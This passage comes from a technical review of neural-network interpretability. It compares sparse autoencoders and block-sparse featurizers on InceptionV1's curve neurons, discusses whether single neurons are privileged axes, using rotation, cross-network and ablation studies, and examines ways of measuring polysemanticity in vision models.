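Bhalla and colleagues found mostly dilution in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They trained SAEs of five designs on one layer and measured how many features were needed to reconstruct shapes such as the loop for days of the week. Adding features kept improving the reconstructions well beyond the number of dimensions each shape occupied. For years, some features fired for one year in every ten and others responded to the decade, so a year's position depended on several features with very different tuning curves.

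Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this also explains why SAE features vary between training runs. The explanation is convenient, though, because it turns a failure of the method into evidence about the network. Supporting it would require showing that the mismatched features from different SAEs cover the same loop.

The same kind of curve family appears in newer architectures. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues trained SAEs on a vision transformer, a classifier that processes an image as a set of patches. In its second layer, they found curve features that each respond to one angle and together cover all angles. This result fits both views, because a network with many separate curve features would produce it, and so would an SAE that splits a single loop into separate features.

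### How a block-sparse featurizer works

To look for whole loops, Fel and colleagues developed the block-sparse featurizer (BSF), whose units are small groups of directions, called blocks. They describe three versions. The one they used on InceptionV1 works as follows:

1. *Measure each block.* A block has $b$ directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other. The BSF calculates the value of each direction for the activations $x$, which gives the block $b$ coordinates. It multiplies all of them by one learned number $\gamma$, which is the same for every block.
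2. *Select a few blocks.* The size of a block's response is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The BSF keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norms and sets the others to zero.
3. *Rebuild the activations.* The BSF multiplies each direction in the selected blocks by its coordinate and adds up the results.

In symbols, if the rows of $D_g$ are the directions of block $g$ and $S$ is the set of selected blocks,

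$$z_g=\gamma D_g x,\qquad \hat{x}=\sum_{g\in S}D_g^\top z_g$$

Training adjusts the directions to reduce the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The BSF is sparse because few blocks are active, but all coordinates in an active block can be nonzero.

A block has no ReLU inside it, so its coordinates can be negative. Suppose a block with two directions has coordinates (0.6, −0.8) for one curve and (−0.6, 0.8) for the same curve rotated by half a turn. The norm is 1 in both cases, so the BSF can select the same block for both curves, and the coordinates distinguish them. A ReLU would set negative coordinates to zero, which would erase the quarter of the circle where both are negative.

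This design leaves no natural set of axes inside a block, because rotating the block's directions within the space they span changes the coordinates but not the norm or the reconstruction. The BSF therefore can't show whether the neurons' own axes are special. It treats ten curve neurons and ten rotated mixtures of them as equivalent, even if the network does not.

Blocks can also make a description shorter. Suppose a BSF has 4,096 blocks of four directions, and eight blocks are active. Identifying the active blocks takes about 81 bits. For an SAE with the same 16,384 directions, identifying 32 active directions would take about 330 bits. A block saves space only if its directions are useful together, because otherwise it leaves a larger error that takes more bits to correct.

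### Tests on known shapes and on a modern model

Fel and colleagues first tested the BSF on artificial data, where they knew the true features. They created 128 features in a 128-dimensional space, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles, spheres and rings. Each sample was the sum of points from four features. For each feature, they found the block whose activity best predicted when the feature was present, and measured how much of the feature's variation that block reconstructed ($R^2$, where 1 is perfect).

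The three versions of the BSF scored between 0.93 and 0.97. An SAE scored about 0.53, even though it could use as many directions for each feature as the shape had dimensions. A method given the true features reached 0.99. Fel and colleagues also repaired a competing method, SMixAE, by allowing negative values and selecting units by their norm, which raised its score from 0.71 to 0.85.

The data match the BSF's assumptions exactly, so these scores show what happens if activations really are sums of a few low-dimensional shapes. They are not evidence that activations have this form. The size of the advantage also depends on the setup. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran an independent test at Columbia University on similar data:

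| Method | Features occur independently | Some features tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, with directions grouped afterwards (two methods) | 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.41 and 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The BSF was still clearly better, and it didn't lose accuracy when features occurred together. But it split some shapes, usually between two blocks that covered directions roughly at right angles to each other. The splitting occurred even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. It varied between training runs, though every shape fitted into a single block in at least one of ten runs. A new selection rule, under which overlapping blocks compete, raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%.

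The true features underlying real activations are unknown, so Fel and colleagues compared how many bits each method needed to describe the activations to a given accuracy. For the image encoder DINOv3, BSFs needed fewer bits than SAEs, and the best block size was usually two to four. They also trained BSFs with larger blocks and measured how many dimensions each block actually used. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a summary by Fel, Kowal and Byun for a wider audience, reports that 32,000 blocks used between two and four dimensions on average, even when each block had room for 16.

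That average is a stable rank, which compares a block's total variation with the variation along its strongest direction. It stays low when one or two directions dominate, even if the block also uses many weaker ones. Fel and colleagues also report the effective rank, which gives the weaker directions more weight. For two of the three BSF versions, it was roughly ten of the 16 dimensions. Most of a block's variation therefore lies in two to four dimensions, but the block may need more to represent its feature fully.

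### One block for every curve orientation

Fel and colleagues then trained a BSF on InceptionV1 and gave the network drawings of curves at every orientation. A single 16-dimensional block stayed active throughout, including at the orientations where the ten neurons leave gaps. They plotted its activity beside that of the curve neurons and the SAE's curve features, each of which responds to only a narrow range of orientations.

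To see how the block represents orientation, they broke its contribution $m(\theta)$ into Fourier harmonics:

$$m(\theta)=m_0+\sum_{\omega\ge1}\big(a_\omega\cos\omega\theta+b_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big)$$

Here $m_0$ is the average contribution, and $a_\omega$ and $b_\omega$ are directions in the space of activations. Each harmonic can use two dimensions. The first harmonic completes one cycle as the curve makes a full turn, so it distinguishes all orientations. The second completes two cycles, so it has the same value when the curve is rotated by 180°. The third repeats every 120°. The first three harmonics accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation in the block's contribution, or 89% in total.

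To see how a detector could arise from these harmonics, suppose a neuron adds all three so that they peak at the same orientation, with amplitudes equal to the square roots of their shares (0.77, 0.42 and 0.35).

| Distance from preferred orientation | First harmonic | Second harmonic | Third harmonic | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 1.54 |
| 45° | 0.54 | 0 | −0.24 | 0.30 |
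| 90° | 0 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| 180° | −0.77 | 0.42 | −0.35 | −0.69 |

The harmonics reinforce each other at the preferred orientation and mostly cancel elsewhere. Their sum is negative when the curve is more than about 54° from the preferred orientation in either direction. After a ReLU, the neuron's response has a single peak and is zero for the opposite curve, much like the responses of neurons in mixed3b. Shifting the harmonics gives a similar neuron for any other orientation without adding dimensions. A neuron can therefore pass the usual tests for a curve detector even though its response comes entirely from a code shared by the whole family.

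Olah and colleagues had noticed earlier that some families of curve neurons repeat after 180° instead of 360°. Fel and colleagues say this is because these neurons read the second harmonic. That must be roughly right as a description, because any response that repeats every 180° contains only even harmonics. To establish it as an explanation, one would have to show that the network computes the second harmonic as a signal and that the neurons get their responses from it.

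### Would separate detectors produce the same harmonics?

Any periodic response can be written as a sum of harmonics, so finding harmonics is not a discovery in itself. Fel and colleagues raised this objection and tested it with a null baseline. They kept only the first harmonic of the block's input and replaced the rest, 56% of the input's variation, with random noise of equal energy. After this altered input passed through the same block, the second and third harmonics each accounted for about 0.04% of the variation. With the real input, these shares were more than 300 times larger. The block was active at every orientation, so the harmonics couldn't have come from it switching on and off either.

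This test rules out noise, but noise was never a likely alternative. Independent noise at 1,800 orientations spreads its energy over hundreds of harmonics, leaving almost nothing in any one of them. Almost any smooth tuning curve would pass. The rival view is that the network has a family of separate detectors, and we can calculate what those would produce.

Suppose each detector has a Gaussian tuning curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ (in radians), and all of them are rotated copies of one another. As a curve turns, the share of the variation in harmonic $\omega$ is proportional to $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2}$, however many detectors there are. With a standard deviation of 20°, the result is very close to the raw response that Fel and colleagues measured:

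| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw response to curves | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Contribution of the block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| First harmonic plus noise, through the block | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Calculated for separate Gaussian detectors | 43.4% | 30.1% | 16.4% | 7.0% |

The width of 20° was chosen to fit, but it is plausible because a detector with that width responds to a curve 45° away at only 8% of its maximum, and 3b:379 is near its threshold at about that distance. The higher harmonics are therefore real, but they arise because the tuning curves are bumps, and narrower bumps would produce more of them. They don't show whether a shared code produces the bumps or results from them.

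The number of dimensions doesn't settle the question either. Three harmonics need six dimensions, or seven if the average response has its own direction, while ten neurons have ten. Replacing hundreds of SAE features with six or seven coordinates would be a major simplification, but replacing ten neurons would simplify much less and would give up units that later layers can use without decoding.

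Fel and colleagues also chose the block size, giving the curve block 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs, to see which ones it would use. Blocks of two to four dimensions usually worked best for DINOv3, but three harmonics wouldn't fit into one block of that size, so a BSF with such blocks would probably have divided the curve representation among several. It is still informative that one block covers every orientation, because Jerpelea and Ananthram found that blocks often fail to keep a whole shape in one block. But Fel and colleagues don't report whether other training runs on InceptionV1 produce the same block, or which layer they used. The comparison with the ten neurons suggests mixed3b. The layer matters because curve neurons in earlier layers still respond weakly to the opposite curve.

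The result also needs independent confirmation. Fel and colleagues work mostly at Goodfire, an interpretability company, with several academic collaborators, and many of them also wrote the study of SAEs and manifolds with Bhalla. The continuous view comes partly from Nick Cammarata, who led the original work on curve neurons and is a co-author of the BSF paper. Jerpelea and Ananthram tested the method independently, but on artificial data, DINOv3 and the image-text model CLIP, not on the curves in InceptionV1.

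### Whether the network computes with the loop

None of these studies shows that InceptionV1 uses the curve loop as a unit. Fel and colleagues measured how the block responds to curves, but they didn't test how changing its coordinates affects later layers.

They did run such an experiment on the image generator SDXL. They prompted it for a picture of a pretzel, set a "pretzel" block to different points in its normal range, and got pretzels with different twists. Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved the activations of Llama-3.1-8B from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. Both results suggest that a network's output can change sensibly as its activations move along a continuous representation. In DINOv3 and CLIP, however, Jerpelea and Ananthram had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see the expected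 effect, because most features were spread over several blocks.

A natural next experiment would be to move a curve along the loop in InceptionV1. One could take an image with a curve at 0°, replace the block's coordinates with those for 45°, and see whether the circle detectors in mixed4a respond as if the curve had turned. But success wouldn't decide between the two views, because changing the coordinates also changes the activations of the ten curve neurons. The circle detectors should respond the same way if they depend on those neurons individually.

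The network's structure is a reason to doubt that later neurons use the loop as a whole. A neuron in the next layer receives a weighted sum of activations, so at each position it can respond only to a direction, not to a block's norm. A circle detector also has to distinguish which orientation is present at each point of the ring, so it needs a slice of the loop, which a curve neuron provides.

A more decisive experiment would keep only the average and the first three harmonics of the curve neurons' activations. If the circle and spiral detectors still worked normally on photographs, those few shared coordinates would be enough to explain what the network uses from the curve neurons. If the detectors failed, the network would also be using details of individual neurons that the smooth loop leaves out.

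## Whether single neurons are better units than arbitrary directions

A curve neuron is only evidence that a network stores features in neurons if other directions look less meaningful. Suppose we gave each of the 480 neurons in mixed3b a random weight, added up their weighted activations, and found that the sum also seemed to detect something. Neuron 3b:379 could still be a good curve detector, but it wouldn't be evidence that neurons are better units than arbitrary directions.

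### Random directions can look meaningful too

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, claimed exactly this. They looked for the images that maximize

$$\langle\phi(x), v\rangle$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of a layer's activations for image $x$ and $v$ is a direction. They first chose directions that each pick out a single neuron, and then chose random ones. They tried this on a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on AlexNet. In both networks, the top images for a random direction seemed as closely related as those for a neuron. One MNIST neuron favored digits with a round lower stroke, for example, and one random direction favored digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the layer's whole space of activations carries the meaning, and that individual neurons have no special role in it.

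This test was weak because it relied on judgment by eye and considered only the strongest responses. The later layers of a classifier tend to give images of the same class similar activations, so the images with the strongest responses along almost any direction may come mostly from one class. The published examples fit this explanation. The top images for one random direction were all 2s, which share many strokes, but the top images for one of the single neurons were almost all 2s too. Top images like these can't show whether neurons are better units than random directions.

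Curve neurons have passed stricter tests, which include tuning curves and images from the whole range of activations. A random mixture of neurons would probably fail those tests. If all 480 neurons in mixed3b get random weights, the ten curve neurons account for about 2% of the total squared weight, so the mixture responds mostly to other things. Even a random mixture of just the ten curve neurons wouldn't look like a curve detector. Each neuron has a one-in-three chance of getting a larger weight than both of its neighbors on the circle of orientations, so the mixture's tuning curve would have about three peaks instead of one.

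A carefully chosen mixture of neurons is a stronger alternative to a single neuron than a random direction is. When the gap between two neighboring curve neurons is shallow, adding them with equal weights can produce a single clean peak between them. Showing that single neurons are better units than random directions is therefore much easier than showing that they are better than every other direction.

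### What happens when the axes rotate

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgment by eye with a score. They assembled a dataset called Broden, in which people had labeled scenes, objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel, and a program had added color names. It contains about 1,200 concepts. The score measures how well a neuron marks the pixels that belong to a concept:

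1. *Set a threshold.* For each neuron $k$, they found the activation $T_k$ that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions.
2. *Mark a region.* They enlarged the neuron's grid of activations to the size of the image and marked every pixel where the activation reached $T_k$. Call this region $M_k(x)$.
3. *Compare it with the labels.* If $L_c(x)$ is the region that people labeled with concept $c$, the score is the intersection over union (IoU), added up over the images:

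$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if the IoU was above 0.04. If a neuron exceeded this threshold for several concepts, they kept the one with the highest IoU. They summarized a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that at least one neuron detects.

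An IoU of 0.04 is a low threshold. If a concept covers as much area as the neuron's marked region, the neuron passes when just 7.7% of that region lies on the concept. This is still about 15 times the overlap we would expect by chance, but a "lamp detector" that barely passes could mark mostly things that aren't lamps. Bau and colleagues therefore checked the labels with human raters. They considered the 194 of 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer (conv5) that people could interpret consistently. Raters accepted 71% of the method's labels for these neurons, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

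"Network Dissection" tested whether neurons are more interpretable than arbitrary directions by rotating the activations of conv5 in an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. A random rotation $Q$ turns the list of activations $f(x)$ into $Qf(x)$, whose axes are each a random mixture of all 256 neurons. The rotation preserves the distances between activations, and undoing it before the next layer leaves the network's outputs unchanged. If most directions were as interpretable as neurons, the rotated axes should have matched about as many concepts.

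Instead, the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Bau and colleagues also rotated the layer gradually, using fractional rotations $Q^\alpha$ that run from no rotation at $\alpha=0$ to the full rotation at $\alpha=1$. The number of detectors declined as the rotation increased.

This convincingly answers the 2013 claim, at least for that layer, because the rotated axes carry the same information but match far fewer concepts. But the test doesn't show that neurons are the best axes. A random direction in a layer of 256 neurons gives each neuron a typical weight of only 1/16, so it blends nearly everything the layer represents. Sparse autoencoders learn much more selective directions, and the rotation test doesn't compare neurons with those.

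The result also applies to curve neurons only by analogy. The tested layer comes later in its network than mixed3b does in InceptionV1. Broden also has no category for shapes such as a curve at one orientation, so even a perfect curve neuron might not count as a detector of anything by this score.

### Why the ReLU makes the neurons' axes special

The rotation test shows that the neurons' axes are unusual. A likely reason is that the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so its effect depends on the axes along which it is applied. Suppose two neurons have values of (1, −1) before the ReLU, which changes them to (1, 0). If we instead rotate the values by 45° first, they become (1.41, 0), which the ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again.

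Curves that bend the wrong way give the curve detector 3b:379 a strongly negative value, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the neuron sends no signal to later layers. This works because a single neuron adds up all the evidence for and against the curve before the ReLU. If the network spread that evidence over many neurons that also carried other features, each ReLU would cut off a different mixture, and the network would need extra weights to repair the result.

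*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests activation functions changed to favor axes other than those of the individual neurons. After training, the activations clustered only around the new axes. This is good evidence that the activation function determines which axes activations cluster around. It doesn't show that those axes are interpretable, since activations can cluster around an axis that mixes several features.

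### Do separate networks and brains share the same axes?

If the neurons' axes were arbitrary, two networks trained separately might represent the same information along different axes. To test for shared axes, researchers match each neuron in one system to the neuron in the other whose responses to some of the stimuli correlate best with its own. They then measure how strongly the matched pairs correlate on the remaining stimuli, and repeat the procedure after randomly rotating one system's activations. A rotation preserves all distances between activations, so if the matches get worse, the original axes must have been partly aligned.

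This procedure comes from Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They applied it to networks for vision and hearing and to sensory areas of the brain, and the original axes matched better across systems than randomly rotated ones. This is the finding as reported by de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, who extended the test to 12 language models. They compared the models with one another and with brain scans of people reading the same sentences:

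| Comparison | Average correlation, original axes | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| One language model with the others | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Models with brain scans, first set of sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Models with brain scans, second set of sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The differences are small but consistent. The original axes did better in all 12 comparisons between models, and all 12 models matched each set of brain scans less well after rotation. The advantage was close to zero in untrained models and grew during training, so most of it is learned.

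De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best matches, a comparison missing from the rotation test on AlexNet. The best rotation beat the original axes for every model and every target, usually by a wide margin, so they call the axes "partially canonical". However, they studied the residual stream, the list of running totals that each layer of a language model adds to, where no activation function acts on each axis separately. They note that Khosla and colleagues found the original axes much closer to the optimum in convolutional networks. This result is more relevant to curve neurons and supports treating neurons in vision models as useful units.

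These neurons could still be polysemantic, since a neuron that responds to both cats and cars could also have a close match in another network. De Varda and colleagues make the same distinction and describe curve neurons as "local readouts of a manifold". On this view, the curve neurons' axes can be special even if the neurons all read from one continuous loop.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that networks share axes because the constraints of a task make particular axes emerge. The idea is that a hard task has few good solutions, so systems that solve it tend to become similar. A well-known example is the edge detectors found both in the early layers of classifiers and in the primary visual cortex.

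If so, a network with unusual axes should perform worse. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset. They trained each network both to predict the labels and to make one of its layers either as similar as possible to a reference network's layer or as different as possible from it. For every layer, the networks trained to match the reference were significantly more accurate than those trained to differ, and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

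The researchers take this as evidence that certain axes help a network with nonlinear activation functions. But their measure of similarity depends on the population as a whole as well as on individual neurons. Training a network to be different may therefore have pushed it away from useful information as well as useful axes. A cleaner test would keep the distances between activations fixed and change only the axes.

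### What happens when researchers remove single neurons

A neuron could be easier to interpret than a random direction without being any more important to the network. To test importance, researchers ablate a neuron, which here means setting its activation to zero for every image, and measure how much worse the network performs.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether neurons that favor one class matter more than others. They measured class selectivity as

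$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for its favorite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all the other classes. The index is 1 for a neuron that is active for only one class and 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all of them.

Morcos and colleagues found that selective neurons were no more important than unselective ones. In a small network trained on MNIST, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was just 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing selective neurons tended to do less damage. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective neurons did no more damage than removing unselective ones. They also trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the five that generalized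 best were less sensitive to the removal of neurons than the five that generalized worst. They warned that studying highly selective neurons might be a misleading way to understand networks.

A curve neuron can be selective for its feature without being selective for any class. Clocks, cups and wheels all contain curves, so a perfect curve detector would respond to many classes. If its average activation were 3 for clocks and 2 for everything else, its class selectivity index would be only 0.2, even if only curves excited it. Morcos and colleagues say that they did not measure feature selectivity. The negative correlation on CIFAR-10 also came mostly from early layers, where we would expect general-purpose detectors of edges and curves. The important unselective neurons could include such detectors, but they could also include neurons that mix unrelated features.

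Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that most of the damage from removing a neuron doesn't show up in overall accuracy. They tested an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene. Removing a neuron that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

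The two sets of results are compatible, because a drop of 23 points in one of 365 equally large classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a neuron's selectivity poorly predicts how much removing it affects overall accuracy. But they found that removing more selective neurons caused larger drops in the worst-affected class. For more than half of the neurons in conv5, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

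Picking the worst-affected of 365 classes will turn up some large accuracy drops by chance, especially with only 200 test images per class. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with random directions, which are equally subject to chance. They rotated the layer, set one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotated back. Removing a neuron reduced accuracy on its worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did, in both AlexNet and the newer ResNet18. It also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was tiny.

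Single neurons match human concepts better than random directions do. The network's decisions about particular classes also depend more on single neurons than on random directions, which the test by Bau and colleagues couldn't show.

Training partly determines how much vision models depend on single neurons. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to conv5, randomly switching off half of its neurons at each training step, the network spread class information more widely. Removing any one neuron then did much less damage, and far fewer neurons in the layer were interpretable. These changes occurred even though the network still had its ReLUs.

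We shouldn't expect removing a curve neuron to have the same effect as removing the bed neuron. A curve at one orientation can help identify hundreds of classes, so removing its detector could harm each of them only slightly. Neighboring curve neurons also respond to overlapping ranges of orientations and could partly make up for the loss. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises this problem for ablation in general. If several neurons carry similar information, removing one may do little harm even though the network relies on the group.

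Ablation also can't show whether a network had to develop selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalizing class selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks did not need to learn class selectivity and that it sometimes made them worse, but *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that it is important during the first epochs (passes through the training data). Both results are about selectivity for classes, so a network might do well without a "clock" neuron and still need curve detectors.

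The closest evidence on curves concerns selectivity for orientation. *Selectivity considered harmful* describes an experiment by Ukita (2018) in which removing neurons with strong orientation preferences from convolutional networks reduced accuracy more than removing neurons with weak ones. Curve neurons also have strong orientation preferences, so this gives some reason to expect them to matter for accuracy. But edge detectors have such preferences too, and none of these ablation studies removed the ten curve neurons in mixed3b.

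Removing all ten curve neurons would show how much InceptionV1 depends on them, but not whether the single neuron is the right unit. Rotating the ten axes among themselves gives ten mixtures that span the same space, so removing those mixtures would have exactly the same effect. It would be better to remove one neuron at a time and compare the result with removing an equal mixture of two neighbors, which can also have a single clean peak. If removing neurons caused larger or more specific errors than removing these mixtures, the neurons' own axes would have a special role in the network. If the errors were about the same, the ten neurons would be one convenient way among many to divide up the range of curves.

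## How many neurons in vision models are polysemantic

Researchers have not agreed on what percentage of neurons are polysemantic in InceptionV1 or any other vision model. They have sorted neurons by hand, grouped the images that activate each neuron most, tested whether people can predict neurons' responses, and used an AI model to evaluate them. The results depend on how finely the researchers divide concepts, which activations they look at, and who or what evaluates the neurons.

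### What a count depends on

A neuron that responds to both cats and dogs is monosemantic if we count mammals as one feature and polysemantic if we count each species separately, as Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. Classifying curve neurons also depends on how broadly we define a feature. Neuron 3b:379 responds to a band of orientations about 90° wide, so it is monosemantic if "a curve near this orientation" is one feature, but polysemantic if every 10° counts as a separate one. The definition matters less for neuron 4e:55, which responds to both cat faces and car fronts, because any category that includes both is too broad to be useful.

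The network's behavior could help us decide whether a neuron represents two concepts or one broader one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts both produce large activations and changing those activations affects what the model does with both concepts. If a neuron responded to cats and dogs but later layers treated them identically, "mammal" would be the better description. But someone still has to decide which concepts are distinct, and the test requires changing the activations of every neuron counted, which none of the measurements below does.

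Neurons also look more polysemantic when researchers examine more of their activations. Dravid and colleagues gave a vision-language model, GPT-5.4, between 2 and 50 of the images that most activated a neuron, and asked whether a single feature explained them all. GPT-5.4 classified fewer neurons as monosemantic when it was given more images. Even 50 images were only the top 0.1% of the 50,000 in the experiment. Leaving out weaker activations matters for 3b:379, whose weak responses are much harder to interpret than its strong ones.

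A fixed list of concepts can distort the count too. Network Dissection, which compares neurons with regions that people have labeled, finds few matches in early layers. In one set of results from MIT CSAIL, only 13 of the 96 neurons in a first convolutional layer match a concept, and most of those concepts are colors or textures such as "veined". First layers consist mainly of edge and color-contrast detectors, so the other 83 neurons may each detect a single feature that is not on the list. A match can also be misleading. The concept that best matched one neuron in mixed3b was "cat", but the neuron seemed to respond to whiskers pointing left.

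### Sorting InceptionV1's early neurons by hand

In 2020, the OpenAI researchers who studied the curve neurons also sorted all 1,056 neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers into families. These layers have 64, 64, 192, 256 and 480 neurons, so the fifth, mixed3b, has almost half of them. For each neuron, they looked at images optimized to excite it, photographs that excited it, and its weights to the layers before and after.

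Most neurons in the first layer detect edges or color contrast. About a quarter of the neurons in the third layer detect lines. Mixed3b has neurons that detect curves, circles, spirals and object boundaries, but many others are hard to describe. Some of these seem to be an early step toward detecting an animal's body part, but they also respond to many other things.

The number of neurons without a family doesn't measure how many neurons are polysemantic, because some of them may respond to one coherent feature that has no simple name. Others seem to respond to several features, such as neuron 44 in the second layer, which Gorton's sparse autoencoder (SAE) later split into several features.

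A neuron assigned to a family may also respond to more than one feature. The researchers studied a few neurons in great detail but gave many others only a few minutes, which is enough to notice what a neuron mainly responds to but not to rule out a second function. They also describe the families as ad hoc, and some as categories of convenience. A broad family such as "textures" could easily include a neuron that responds to two unrelated textures. The classification is good evidence that many early neurons have a recognizable main feature, but it doesn't show how many have only one.

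### Grouping the images that excite a neuron

If a neuron responds to two unrelated things, different neurons in the layer below should excite it in each case. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, used this idea to split neurons in the second-to-last layer of three ResNets, an older family of convolutional classifiers. For each neuron $k$, they took the 100 images that activated it most and calculated how much every neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed:

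$$R_i=A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

Here $A_i$ and $A_k$ are the activations of the two neurons, and the derivative measures how strongly a small change in $A_i$ would change $A_k$. Each image has a list of contributions. The researchers used k-means clustering to sort the 100 lists into two groups and treated each group as a separate "virtual" neuron.

This worked well on some neurons. One ResNet-50 neuron split into lipstick and boars, which are unrelated. Another split into white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings, which could reasonably count as a single feature. Other neurons seemed to respond to only one feature even before splitting, including one for lines and one for the structure of coral.

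Dreyer and colleagues compared neurons using CLIP, a model that turns each image into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that images with similar content have similar embeddings. They used k-means to sort each neuron's images into two groups by their embeddings, then subtracted the average distance within groups from the average distance between them. A large difference suggests that the neuron responds to two distinct things. But k-means produces two groups whether or not there are two features, and the difference has no natural cutoff above which a neuron counts as polysemantic.

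Splitting neurons by their inputs can also divide a single feature. InceptionV1 has neurons that detect dog heads facing either left or right. Olah and colleagues count each of these neurons as responding to one feature, but Dreyer and colleagues' method would probably split each into a left-facing and a right-facing detector.

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to correct for groups that arise by chance. They studied the last two stages of ResNet-50, called layer3 and layer4. For each neuron, they took the 50 image patches with the highest activations, sorted the patches' CLIP embeddings into two to five groups, and calculated three scores:

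- $S$ measures how well separated the groups are.
- $Q$ measures how closely the groups match the class labels of the images.
- $D$ measures how clearly each group fits one text description better than the next best.

They compared each of the three scores with 20 randomized versions and converted the result to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. The polysemanticity index is the product of these three numbers, so a neuron at chance level on all of them has an index of $0.5^3=0.125$.

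For most of the high-scoring neurons in layer4, the patches fell into two or three groups. The patches for one of them, channel 1680, were split almost evenly between column-like structures and foliage. Channel 1721, also in layer4, responded consistently to dog faces and scored lower.

One reason not to rely on this index is that its reported results are hard to reconcile with the procedure described. Gupta and Kumar say they produced the randomized versions of $S$, their baseline, by rotating the embeddings at random. But a rotation leaves all the distances between embeddings unchanged, so the groups would be just as well separated afterwards, and $S$ should distinguish real neurons from the baseline no better than chance. They nevertheless report that $S$ distinguishes the two perfectly in layer4.

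The ranking of neurons is also unstable. When Gupta and Kumar used 40 patches per neuron instead of 50, the new ranking correlated with the original at only about 0.42. When they replaced the model that encodes the text descriptions, the old and new $D$ scores correlated at about 0.21. A neuron could therefore look highly polysemantic in one version of the test and ordinary in another.

Gupta and Kumar also tested whether the groups affect a neuron's response by replacing the patch that most activated each of ten high-scoring neurons in layer4. A patch from the same group raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's typical range, while a patch from a different group lowered it. They see this as confirmation that the groups are real. But every patch came from the neuron's 50 strongest, so if the neuron simply responded to either of two features, a patch from the other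 group should also excite it strongly. The drop could mean that the patch no longer fitted its surroundings, or that the neuron depends on context that the patch doesn't contain.

### Scoring similarity and testing people

Another approach avoids groups and measures how similar a neuron's images are to one another. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes a monosemanticity score that averages the similarity of all pairs of images, giving more weight to images that activate the neuron strongly. If $a_n$ is the activation for image $n$ and $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of images $n$ and $m$, we can write the score as

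$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\ne m}a_na_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\ne m}a_na_m}$$

It ranges from −1 to 1, and it has the advantage of including weaker activations instead of a fixed number of top images.

However, this score can rank a polysemantic neuron above a good curve detector. Suppose a neuron responds equally to ten pictures of cats and ten of cars. If two pictures of the same kind have a similarity of 0.9, and a cat and a car have a similarity of 0.3, the neuron scores 0.58. Now suppose a curve neuron responds equally to pictures of a clock, a cup, a wheel and many other objects, all containing the same arc. If any two of these pictures have a similarity of 0.3, the neuron scores only 0.3.

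The score is also a questionable way to compare neurons with SAE features. If an SAE split one curve feature into "curves on clocks" and "curves on wheels", each part would score higher than the original, but dividing a coherent feature by object is not a sign that the SAE found better units.

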